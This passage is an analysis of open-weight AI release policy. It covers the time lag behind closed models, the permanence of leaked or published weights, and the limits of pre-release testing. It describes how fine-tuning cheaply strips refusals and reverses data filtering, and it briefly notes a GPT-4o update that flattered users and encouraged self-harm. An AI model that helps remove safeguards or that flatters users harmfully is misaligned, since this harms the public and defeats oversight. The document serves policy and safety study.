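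### How long until an equivalent model appears

The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. This lag is a reasonable first estimate of *D* for a model as good as the best closed ones.

Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the leading model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By this lenient test, the average lag was four months. It grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

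In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, the equivalent figure was three months, so open models' general lag has not clearly shrunk. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. Open models may do worse on private tests because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

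AISI measured hacking ability separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, the easiest suitable for a data analyst and the hardest for someone with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks. Taking over one network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter than four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

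Later results for GLM-5.3 conflict. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for Epoch, puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. But Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which would imply no lag. It trailed both on a test of exploiting them. The results Axios reported appear to come from the model's developer, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Inferring *D* from any single benchmark would not be safe.

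The lag also varies by ability and by user. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture. It also lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to misuse a model but can't rent larger hardware may therefore have to wait longer than the headline figures. If *D* is four to seven months and the other invented values stay the same, the restriction prevents 36 to 63 incidents.

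These figures apply to a model at the closed frontier, and the leading open-weight models are behind it. If a rule holds back one of those open models, misusers only have to wait for another open developer to catch up. For example, the weights of GLM-5.3, which Barry ranks first among open models for hacking, were public by about mid-September, judging by Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Blocking Kimi K3's weights in July would therefore have delayed open access to hacking ability at K3's level by about six weeks. At *D* = 1.5, the formula gives 13.5 incidents instead of 36.

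### Rules that bind only some developers

A national rule can leave *D* shorter still, because the delay ends as soon as any developer outside the rule publishes an equivalent model. If developer *i* would need *Tᵢ* months to do so, and *n* developers are outside the rule, then:

*D = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)*

Adding a developer to this list can shorten *D* but never lengthen it. If the United States had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo in December 2026, *D* would have been close to zero for most misuses, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and stronger overall. A Chinese rule that blocked the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably have had a larger effect, because the best American and French open models were weaker and their developers would have needed time to match it.

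Competitors also keep working during a delay. Axios describes Chinese companies pressing ahead with models tuned for hacking while some American companies slow their releases over security risks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the main reason Chinese companies stay near the frontier is probably that American companies test their models for months before release, which gives Chinese companies time to improve their own. If an American rule held back an open model for six months and a Chinese company released an equally capable open model after two, the last four months of the delay would prevent little harm.

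A government can lengthen *D* by getting other countries to adopt similar rules, or by applying its own to foreign developers. The effect depends on the fastest developer the rules don't cover, so an agreement that covers nine of the ten leading companies may achieve little if the tenth is nearly as good as the others.

### Small risks that add up

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the number of incidents by 2% over the previous level. A regulator who blocks only models that add 5% or more will approve all of them, and after 20 releases there will be 49% more incidents than at the start.

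Each approval raises the baseline for the next, and a baseline tied to closed models can rise in the same way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive evaluation for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. Open models could become more dangerous each year without ever meeting that condition, as long as they stayed a few months behind. The closed frontier is moving quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could have similar abilities in the first half of 2027 and still be behind the closed frontier.

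People who favour marginal-risk analysis can reasonably reply that the baseline need not move. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the status quo. An analyst could compare each release with the tools available on a fixed date, or compare a world in which developers publish every model above some level of ability with one in which they publish none. Zhang points out that agreeing on the alternative may be difficult, but either comparison would show the accumulated 49% increase. Better defences could offset some of that increase, which is why the framework includes them.

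The objection is therefore sound against approving releases one by one with a moving baseline, but it doesn't make restricting a single release more effective. Blocking the twelfth of those 20 models would avoid an increase of about 2%, and only until the next equivalent model appeared. Accumulation better supports a rule covering every model above a certain level of ability, because such a rule would remove many of the substitutes and lengthen the delay. In the table, this is a move from the middle towards the bottom right.

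### Whether defenders use the time

So far the formula has assumed that misuse resumes at its usual rate after a delay. A delay prevents more harm if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software or get better at detecting attacks. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

In the original example, the model would cause 10 additional incidents a month once released, after allowing for substitution (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). If defenders use the four-month delay to prevent a fifth of those incidents over the following year, they prevent 24 more, or about 22 after multiplying by *k*, which raises the total from 36 to about 58. This gain includes only incidents prevented by work that defenders would not have done without the delay. A delay has the separate benefit of giving officials time to learn more about the model.

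Some developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Zhipu postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The dates suggest the delay lasted about a month. Zhipu's example shows that a developer can arrange early access for defenders, but not what the partners fixed in that time.

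Lambert, who writes about open models and says he is no expert in cybersecurity, had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and that little had changed more than a month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of that month Lambert was less confident but largely kept to his view. He pointed to more people working on fixes and to reports that incident responders were under strain. The rise in disclosures is hard to interpret because it could mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, or that attackers have started to exploit them. Neither explanation would show that defenders had made good use of the months before.

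After defenders fix a flaw, they also have to get the fix to users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already public, so the model could use them to identify the flaws in the older version. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, as Lambert notes. But if defenders use a delay to write more fixes without delivering them faster, they may give attackers more public fixes to turn into attacks.

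Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. No published study appears to have measured how many organisations act on such warnings, or how much more they do when a release is delayed.

A few extra months would probably help some defenders much more than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A browser maker that updates its software automatically could protect many people within a four-month delay, while a hospital with old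 equipment might need years. A restriction would also deprive some defenders of a tool they need. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model during the July attack, and early access for selected partners would have helped it only if it had been one of them.

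## What a release makes permanent

A developer can end a delay at any time but can't take back weights it has published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". That is true of the copies but only partly true of the harm a release adds, because people may stop using the copies, and a newer model may soon give misusers the same abilities anyway.

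### Four powers a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from everyone, replace it with a corrected version, see what people do with it, and cut off a single user. A developer who publishes the weights gives up all four powers over any copy that someone else runs.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If similar faults had turned up in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have deleted its download page and published better weights, but existing copies would have kept working as before.

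OpenAI's control over GPT-4o also allowed it to push the bad update to users. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model keeps the version it tested until it decides to switch, so it can avoid bad updates but also miss good ones.

The other two powers concern individual users. A closed developer can notice that an account is requesting thousands of phishing emails and shut that account down. An open-weight developer has no user accounts and usually learns of misuse only if someone reports it. These powers are lost completely only for copies on private machines, since cloud hosts keep some control over their customers.

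The developer of a closed model keeps these powers only while the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop the most capable attackers. A thief who published the weights would make the model as hard to recall as an open one.

### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

Meta did not intend to release its first LLaMA models to the public, and it tried to stop them from spreading. On 24 February 2023, it offered four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to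 shut down.

In an interview, shawwn (2023), a developer who helped spread the models, described what happened next. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, but among its files he found the leaker's download link, which still worked and led to Meta's servers. He publicised the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, he had put a full copy on a Cloudflare service with free downloads. He assumed that thousands of people then got the models, though he had no count.

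On 20 March Meta sent its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, made up of shawwn's original and other people's copies of it. The repositories appear to have contained a script for downloading the weights, so removing them took away a convenient way to get the files but did not remove the files themselves. CyberScoop reported that the model was by then easy to get through several torrents. According to Vice, Hugging Face's chief executive had also cautioned users against uploading the weights.

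Users uploaded them anyway. One copy of the smallest model, *jeffwan/llama-7b-hf* (2023), dates from 27 March, a week after Meta's notice. Featherless, a service that runs open models for customers, still listed it in June 2026. Another copy, huggyllama's *llama-7b*, was downloaded 189,033 times in one month in mid-2026, more than three years after the leak. Its uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has already approved their application for access.

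Meta's experience is evidence that a developer can quickly lose control of a model's weights. It is weaker evidence that enforcement can achieve little, because a copy that stays openly on the largest host for years has probably not faced a determined effort to remove it. Meta also had less reason to pursue copies of the first Llama models once it published the weights of later ones itself.

### How Stable Diffusion 1.5 outlived its page

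The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, on Hugging Face and removed it in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* describes the removed model as an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, without giving the version number. The Stanford Internet Observatory had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery and found links to sexual images of children in the index of web images used to train such models. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. A researcher at Berkeley had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public.

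The model's licence allowed other people to redistribute it, and they did. One copy, hyliu's *sd1.5backup*, a 15.2-gigabyte archive, was uploaded to Hugging Face at about the time of the removal. In April 2025 another copy, ckpt's *sd15*, had 9,410 downloads in a month. That September DeepInfra still offered the model as an online service, which customers could use without downloading anything.

Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were still available two years after its removal. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive online in July 2026, directs users to another copy whose hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) matches the original's. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* comes from a mirror unconnected with Runway that was online in August 2026. Others were still building on the model. That same month, Hugging Face hosted a version that someone had converted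 from one of the replacement copies for use with different software.

Runway's removal therefore changed where people could download the model but had little effect on its availability. But Runway showed no sign of wanting the copies taken down, and no government is known to have ordered their removal. A host that searched for matching files could have made the model harder to find.

### What can change after release

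Even without such a search, removing a model causes some inconvenience. In aki0327's forum post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, which was online in July 2025, a user who wanted to train the model further could not download it or accept its licence because the original page was gone. One reply directed the user to a repository with the same content. Bengio and colleagues consider removal by hosts a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to motivated ones. The barrier weakens when somebody automates the copying. Civitai, an image-model site, had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found that users had moved such models from Civitai to Hugging Face using software that uploaded them in batches.

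Hosted access can end as well. Clarifai's *Decommissioning Legacy Models* announced that the hosting company would drop most of its older models on 31 December 2025 because it was upgrading its infrastructure. For a customer without suitable hardware, losing a model's last host is much like a recall. A release is therefore harder to undo in practice when the model is small. Few individuals could run a large model such as Ergo if every cloud service dropped it, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary computer, so its users don't need a host.

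The cost of running a given model tends to fall as hardware improves and people publish compressed versions. A model can also become more useful after its release without any change to the weights. According to shawwn, early users thought LLaMA's writing was poor because Meta's example code used bad settings. He changed how the program chose each next word, added a penalty for repetition, and then judged the output close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3. This was one enthusiast's impression, but it illustrates why a test at the time of release may miss some of what a model will later do.

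Technical support can also end. Developers stop fixing old models, and software makers may stop supporting the models' file formats, though converting a model to another format, as was done with Stable Diffusion, can solve the format problem.

### How long old models stay in use

No published study appears to have measured how quickly people abandon old open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. So new models can become popular quickly, but the figure doesn't show whether people stopped using the models they overtook.

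Monthly downloads of huggyllama's copy of LLaMA suggest that old models can still have many users, although automated traffic probably inflates the figure. Downloads can also understate use, because people who have the file don't need to download it again, so a fall in downloads would not prove that people had stopped using the model.

How quickly a released model is displaced probably depends on what people want it for. A model that helps attackers find software flaws becomes less valuable as vendors fix those flaws and users install the updates. Victims of fake sexual images have no update to install, so a model that makes those images does not lose value in this way. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations behind,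 but an old model is usually good enough for this purpose.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that misuse of an old model causes 10 harmful incidents a month. If that misuse halves every year, it will cause about 170 incidents over five years, compared with 600 if it never falls. The difference would not mean that 430 incidents had been prevented, because some of the misusers would have moved to a newer model. Newer models reduce this harm only if they are harder to misuse and misusers have some reason to switch to them.

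### What this means for laws

A rule on new releases doesn't remove the copies people already have. If every government banned new open-weight releases tomorrow, people who already had Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep and share it. The ban could prevent only harm that required a better model than those already in circulation. In the formula for one restriction, these older models raise *r*, the share of misusers who succeed with another tool. Each more capable release raises *r* further, so the same ban will prevent less harm if governments adopt it later. Legislators can still regulate the hosts and users of existing copies, but they would have to reach many more people than with a rule on developers.

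If the European Commission fined a company 3% of its turnover for a dangerous release, every copy would still work. The fine could still prevent harm by making that company and its competitors more careful next time. Fines are a weak threat to anonymous leakers and to hobbyists who publish derivatives, since they have little to lose and may be hard to find. Even companies can disagree about who controls a release. *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, records a request from Stability AI to take down Runway's release as a leak of its intellectual property. Stability AI later withdrew the request.

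A law can require a developer to repair a flaw, but the repair reaches only the users who choose to install it. Fine-tuned models are harder to repair. If Alibaba corrected one of its Qwen models, people who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat their work on the new one, and many would have no reason to return to a finished project. Updates work best for accidental faults, which most users want to fix, but do little about a dangerous ability, because the people who want to misuse it are the least likely to update.

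Wrongly permitting a release is also harder for a regulator to correct than wrongly refusing one. The regulator can later permit a release it refused, though the benefits in the meantime are lost, but withdrawing permission after a release has little effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that if a developer reclassifies a released model as unacceptably dangerous, the response move to the wider ecosystem, since the release cannot be reversed.

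The size of this difference can be expressed roughly as:

*cost of a wrong refusal = b × t*

*cost of a wrong permission = h × L*

Here *b* is the net benefit lost per month from a wrong refusal, *h* is the net harm added per month by a wrong permission, *t* is the number of months before the regulator corrects a refusal, and *L* is the number of months the released copies add harm. If *b* and *h* are both 10, *t* is 6 and *L* is 36, the wrong refusal loses 60 units of net benefit and the wrong permission adds 360 units of net harm. The regulator can shorten *t* by reviewing its decisions sooner, but has little control over *L*.

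The copies stop adding harm once misusers could have done the same things with an equivalent model from another developer. If that happens after four months, *L* is 4 and the loss from wrongly permitting the release is only 40, less than the loss from wrongly refusing it. Permanence therefore matters most when a model offers misusers something no other developer is about to release. In such a case, being able to decide later has some value, which economists call option value.

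A regulator can keep that option for longer by approving a release in stages, starting with access through the developer's own service, which the developer can switch off. Sending the weights to selected researchers is riskier than it may seem, because that was how Meta lost control of LLaMA.

### Whether a refusal can also be permanent

Supporters of open release can reply that blocking a release does lasting damage too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some research on how models work requires direct access to their weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. If a government had blocked R1 for a year, researchers could have started this work only a year later. Flaws they would have found during that year might have stayed in other models as well.

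A refusal can also leave customers dependent on a few suppliers. A company that can't get a suitable open model may build its products around a closed one, train its staff to use it and sign a long contract. An open-weight developer that can't publish may run out of money. Permitting the release two years later would make the model available, but it wouldn't bring back the developer or remove the expense of switching for customers. By then the model might be too old for anyone to want. A wrong refusal can therefore cause losses after *t*, which the formula leaves out.

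Nobody knows how large these losses would be. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they inferred possible benefits from research on open science and open-source software. Their inference reasonably suggests that the benefits exist, but it can't be used to set a value for *b*.

For a single model, a government can usually correct a wrong refusal much more easily than a wrong permission. It can lift the refusal as soon as it recognises the mistake, but it has no comparable way to stop misuse of a model it wrongly allowed to be released. While a refusal is in force, researchers and companies can often use other open models, as can misusers. Research lost during a wrong refusal is still as hard to recover as money lost to fraudsters after a wrong permission.

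Mistakenly restricting releases becomes harder to undo when a rule covers every capable model for years. If the rule were later lifted, researchers would have no recent open model to use, and the companies that might have made one could have closed or changed their business. Yet a rule this broad is also likely to prevent the most harm.

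## What testing and safeguards before release achieve

Most proposals for open-weight models apply before release, because nobody can recall copies that people already have. Under these proposals, the developer would test the model with the kinds of changes a misuser could make, build in safeguards that survive modification, and withhold the weights if the remaining risk is above a threshold. All three measures appear in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu.

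These requirements work in different ways. Withholding a model's weights keeps copies out of circulation. A durable safeguard lets copies circulate but limits what people can do with them. A test prevents harm only if a bad result leads the developer to withhold the model or make it safer.

### Why testing the published version is not enough

Before publishing a model, developers commonly train it to refuse harmful requests. This is a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, because people can remove ordinary refusals quickly and cheaply. The Financial Times found this in its own test in May 2026. Casper and colleagues find thousands of text models online that someone has already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, so many misusers don't have to do it themselves. Filters that a developer publishes alongside the weights are weaker still, because users can choose not to run them.

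A test of the published version can badly understate what a model could do for a misuser once its safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures this difference by comparing models' dangerous abilities in biochemistry and hacking with and without safeguards. It covers models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap was wider for larger models, so a high refusal rate is least informative about what the largest models could do without safeguards. The comparison covers what people could do with a modified copy, not how many do it.

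### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI carried out one of the most detailed published tests of a modified model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

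The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking training barely helped, and every model the researchers tried in five simulated networks scored zero unless they gave it hints.

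OpenAI judged that any biological ability gpt-oss added would not significantly advance the frontier. The researchers didn't give rival open models the same malicious training, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous beside them than it was. Other weaknesses of the test understate the risk. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try teaching the model the hazardous material they had earlier filtered out. A reassuring result also goes out of date, and newer OpenAI models have since broken into AISI's hardest simulated network.

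OpenAI invited outsiders to criticise its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and, in METR's view, at least partly addressed the six most urgent. The main gap was that OpenAI neither published the internal thresholds it said it had set in advance for "High" biological risk nor shared them with METR. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not what score would have stopped the release.

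The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider a better-funded actor, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

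The experiment measured what modified copies of the model could do, so its evidence is about the step where people modify and use a model. It also offers some evidence about the developer's decision, because OpenAI says the results contributed to its choice to release. But because OpenAI did release the model, the experiment can't show whether it would have withheld the model after a worse result.

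### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A misuser cannot unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on biology that could help in making weapons. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove from the final phase of training. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

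The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary models on questions related to biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. On a version of the test that hid the multiple-choice options, they did no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted regaining the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text), more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a hospital that adapted such a model to take notes would probably not restore it by accident.

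Filtering was much less effective when someone gave the model a passage containing the missing information, because the model could find and use the answer. Adding a second method, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics, reduced this problem, but no combination the researchers tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. A novice might still want help understanding it.

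Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning also cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing and that reversing the filter costs less than $100. These figures assume that the attacker has the necessary skill and already has suitable data.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, ran a similar experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins as language models learn patterns in text. Developers typically publish the weights of such models. The researchers trained versions with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins, more so in the larger models, but changed little on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins then restored its lost performance,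 at a cost of $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering the training data might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has shown this at the scale of Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In one version of the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the measured decline in its ability to predict protein sequences. A filter could therefore lower the average score considerably but have little effect on the model's predictions for the viruses that most worry regulators.

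Not every filter works. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues infer that results depend on how a developer filters, though companies disclose too little for a precise comparison. On the evidence so far, they think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for behaviour such as toxic language. Hacking is hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

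Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by suppressing unwanted knowledge during training, with medical knowledge standing in for hazardous material. To predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one protected by filtering alone. Nobody has tested whether the same multiple applies to the *Deep Ignorance* models. If it did, a $50 attack on them would cost about $1,000, which might discourage a curious teenager but not a criminal group with a budget.

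These experiments all concern the step at which people modify a copy of the model. They measure how much ability the developer removed and what resources an attacker needs to restore it. None of them included real misusers deciding whether restoring it was worth those resources.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

To filter training data, a developer must decide what to exclude before an expensive training run. Other methods work on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Some try to make the model forget this material, which researchers call unlearning, while others train it to resist later fine-tuning. Both kinds would be easier to adopt if their effects lasted.

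Independent tests suggest that safeguards designed to withstand tampering mostly fail. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, and found current defences largely unsuccessful. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers chose different attacks and measures, which made it easier for a defence to look durable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading unlearning methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, so the knowledge they were meant to remove was evidently still in the weights.

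*TamperBench* also compared base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. This training had opposite effects on resistance to tampering in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that either type is harder to modify, and would have to test each model.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removal expensive, but that helps only if many misusers have to bear the expense. Suppose it costs *c* dollars to remove a safeguard, and one person does so and publishes the result for *n* others to download. The average cost is then:

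*cost per misuser = c ÷ n*

With invented values of *c* = 2,000 and *n* = 1,000, each misuser's share is $2, though in practice people who download a modified copy pay nothing. A safeguard that costs 20 times as much to remove would still protect nobody once a modified copy was easy to find. The cost of removal matters more when attackers keep their modified models to themselves, as an intelligence agency might, or when hosts quickly remove published copies.

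### Where to set the threshold

Withholding the weights is the only one of the three requirements that still works when built-in safeguards fail. The *Framework* sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. Zhipu, which co-wrote the *Framework*, had already released GLM-5.3 in stages, so the yellow zone partly describes its existing practice.

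The *Framework* argues that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers of closed models can monitor and block users. This is sensible, but the *Framework* doesn't specify how much lower, and nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It recommends an overall judgment based on the model's abilities, its likely misusers, the setting in which it will be used, and society's capacity to cope with the harm, so two competent reviewers could put a model with the same scores in different risk zones. A law would be easier to enforce if it named a test and a maximum score, though developers could then train their models to score just below it.

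Whether a model crosses even a precise threshold depends on who the tester assumes will misuse it. A model that "could help a novice" might help a chemistry graduate with a year to spare but not a teenager with a weekend. Zhang proposes that developers specify this person before they run an evaluation, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to release a model could look at the results and then decide to consider only unskilled attackers.

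Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger's testimony to Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a bad test result is a stronger reason to withhold weights than a good result is to publish them. A threshold rule would still keep some models' weights from being released if developers obeyed it. The amount of harm prevented would depend on the marginal risk of those models.

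### What developers do without a binding rule

Most developers have not met these standards voluntarily. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, reviewed how developers evaluated the open-weight models they released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation methods mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones, and it proposes a different approach. Of the 37 model families it assessed against four criteria, only one met all four, and most met none.

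*Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a company-by-company assessment by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, records no tamper-resistant safeguards in open releases from Meta, xAI, Zhipu and Alibaba. Such safeguards do poorly in independent tests, so some of these companies may have decided that adding them was not worth the effort.

These reviews measure what developers do before release largely without enforceable rules, because the European Commission could not yet fine developers under the AI Act. A developer could also fail RAND's criteria, which are not law, without breaking any rule. The figure of one in 37 doesn't measure how dangerous the other 36 model families were. Few small developers could afford a test attack as large as OpenAI's, and it might be a waste of money for a weak model.

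The figure suggests that a binding rule could greatly increase the amount of testing. If a law required all four of RAND's practices and 30 of the next 37 families met them, the change in developers' behaviour would be easy to see. But that change would not show that developers had withheld any models or that the law had prevented any attacks.

The research behind these proposals comes from a fairly small group of people. Stephen Casper worked on the RAND review, *Deep Ignorance* and the survey of open technical problems, and commented on the *Framework*. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected groups would be, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the results.

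### From test scores to harm

None of this research counted victims. The connection between a model's abilities and the harm it adds can be written as:

*added harm = a × (p₁ − p₀) × v*

Here *a* is the number of people who attempt a particular misuse, *p₁* is their chance of success with the modified model, *p₀* is their chance with the best alternative, and *v* is the average harm from a success. A capability test provides evidence mainly about *p₁*. Comparing the model with existing ones gives some idea of *p₀*, but an evaluator can't learn *a* from either method.

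Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt a harmful task and a model raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%, adding 10 successes. Now suppose that filtering the training data halves the model's score on a test of relevant knowledge. With that same test result, the filter might prevent five of the 10 added successes if lack of knowledge was what held these people back, or none if their difficulty was laboratory technique.

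A test score can predict harm only if the test measures what stops people from misusing a model. Multiple-choice questions measure this poorly. O'Brien and colleagues say that their benchmark tests factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. They also found that always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet exists for converting their protein models' scores into biological risk.

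The tester's modifications must also resemble those a misuser would make. OpenAI's engineers overestimated *p₁* if they got more out of gpt-oss than any criminal could, and underestimated it if a hobbyist later finds a better method. The number of people who try to misuse a model matters just as much. A modest image generator can do a great deal of harm because many people want to misuse it, while a model with high virology scores may do none for years because nobody capable of misusing it wants to.

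The cost of removing a safeguard limits harm only if it exceeds what misusers are willing to pay, they cannot download a copy that someone else has modified, and they have no equally useful model to turn to. Removing the filters in these experiments cost less than $100, which would probably not deter anyone seriously planning an attack, though it might stop people who are just curious.

Hacking tests are more realistic, since software that breaks into a simulated network may also work on a real one. Wallace and colleagues caution that their simulated networks were still simpler than a real company's systems. In biology, researchers can run what Zhang calls human uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. A good trial would estimate *p₁* − *p₀* more directly than a quiz does, at least for harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. It would still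 leave *a* unknown, because volunteers attempt the task only at the researchers' request.

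## Which controls remain after release

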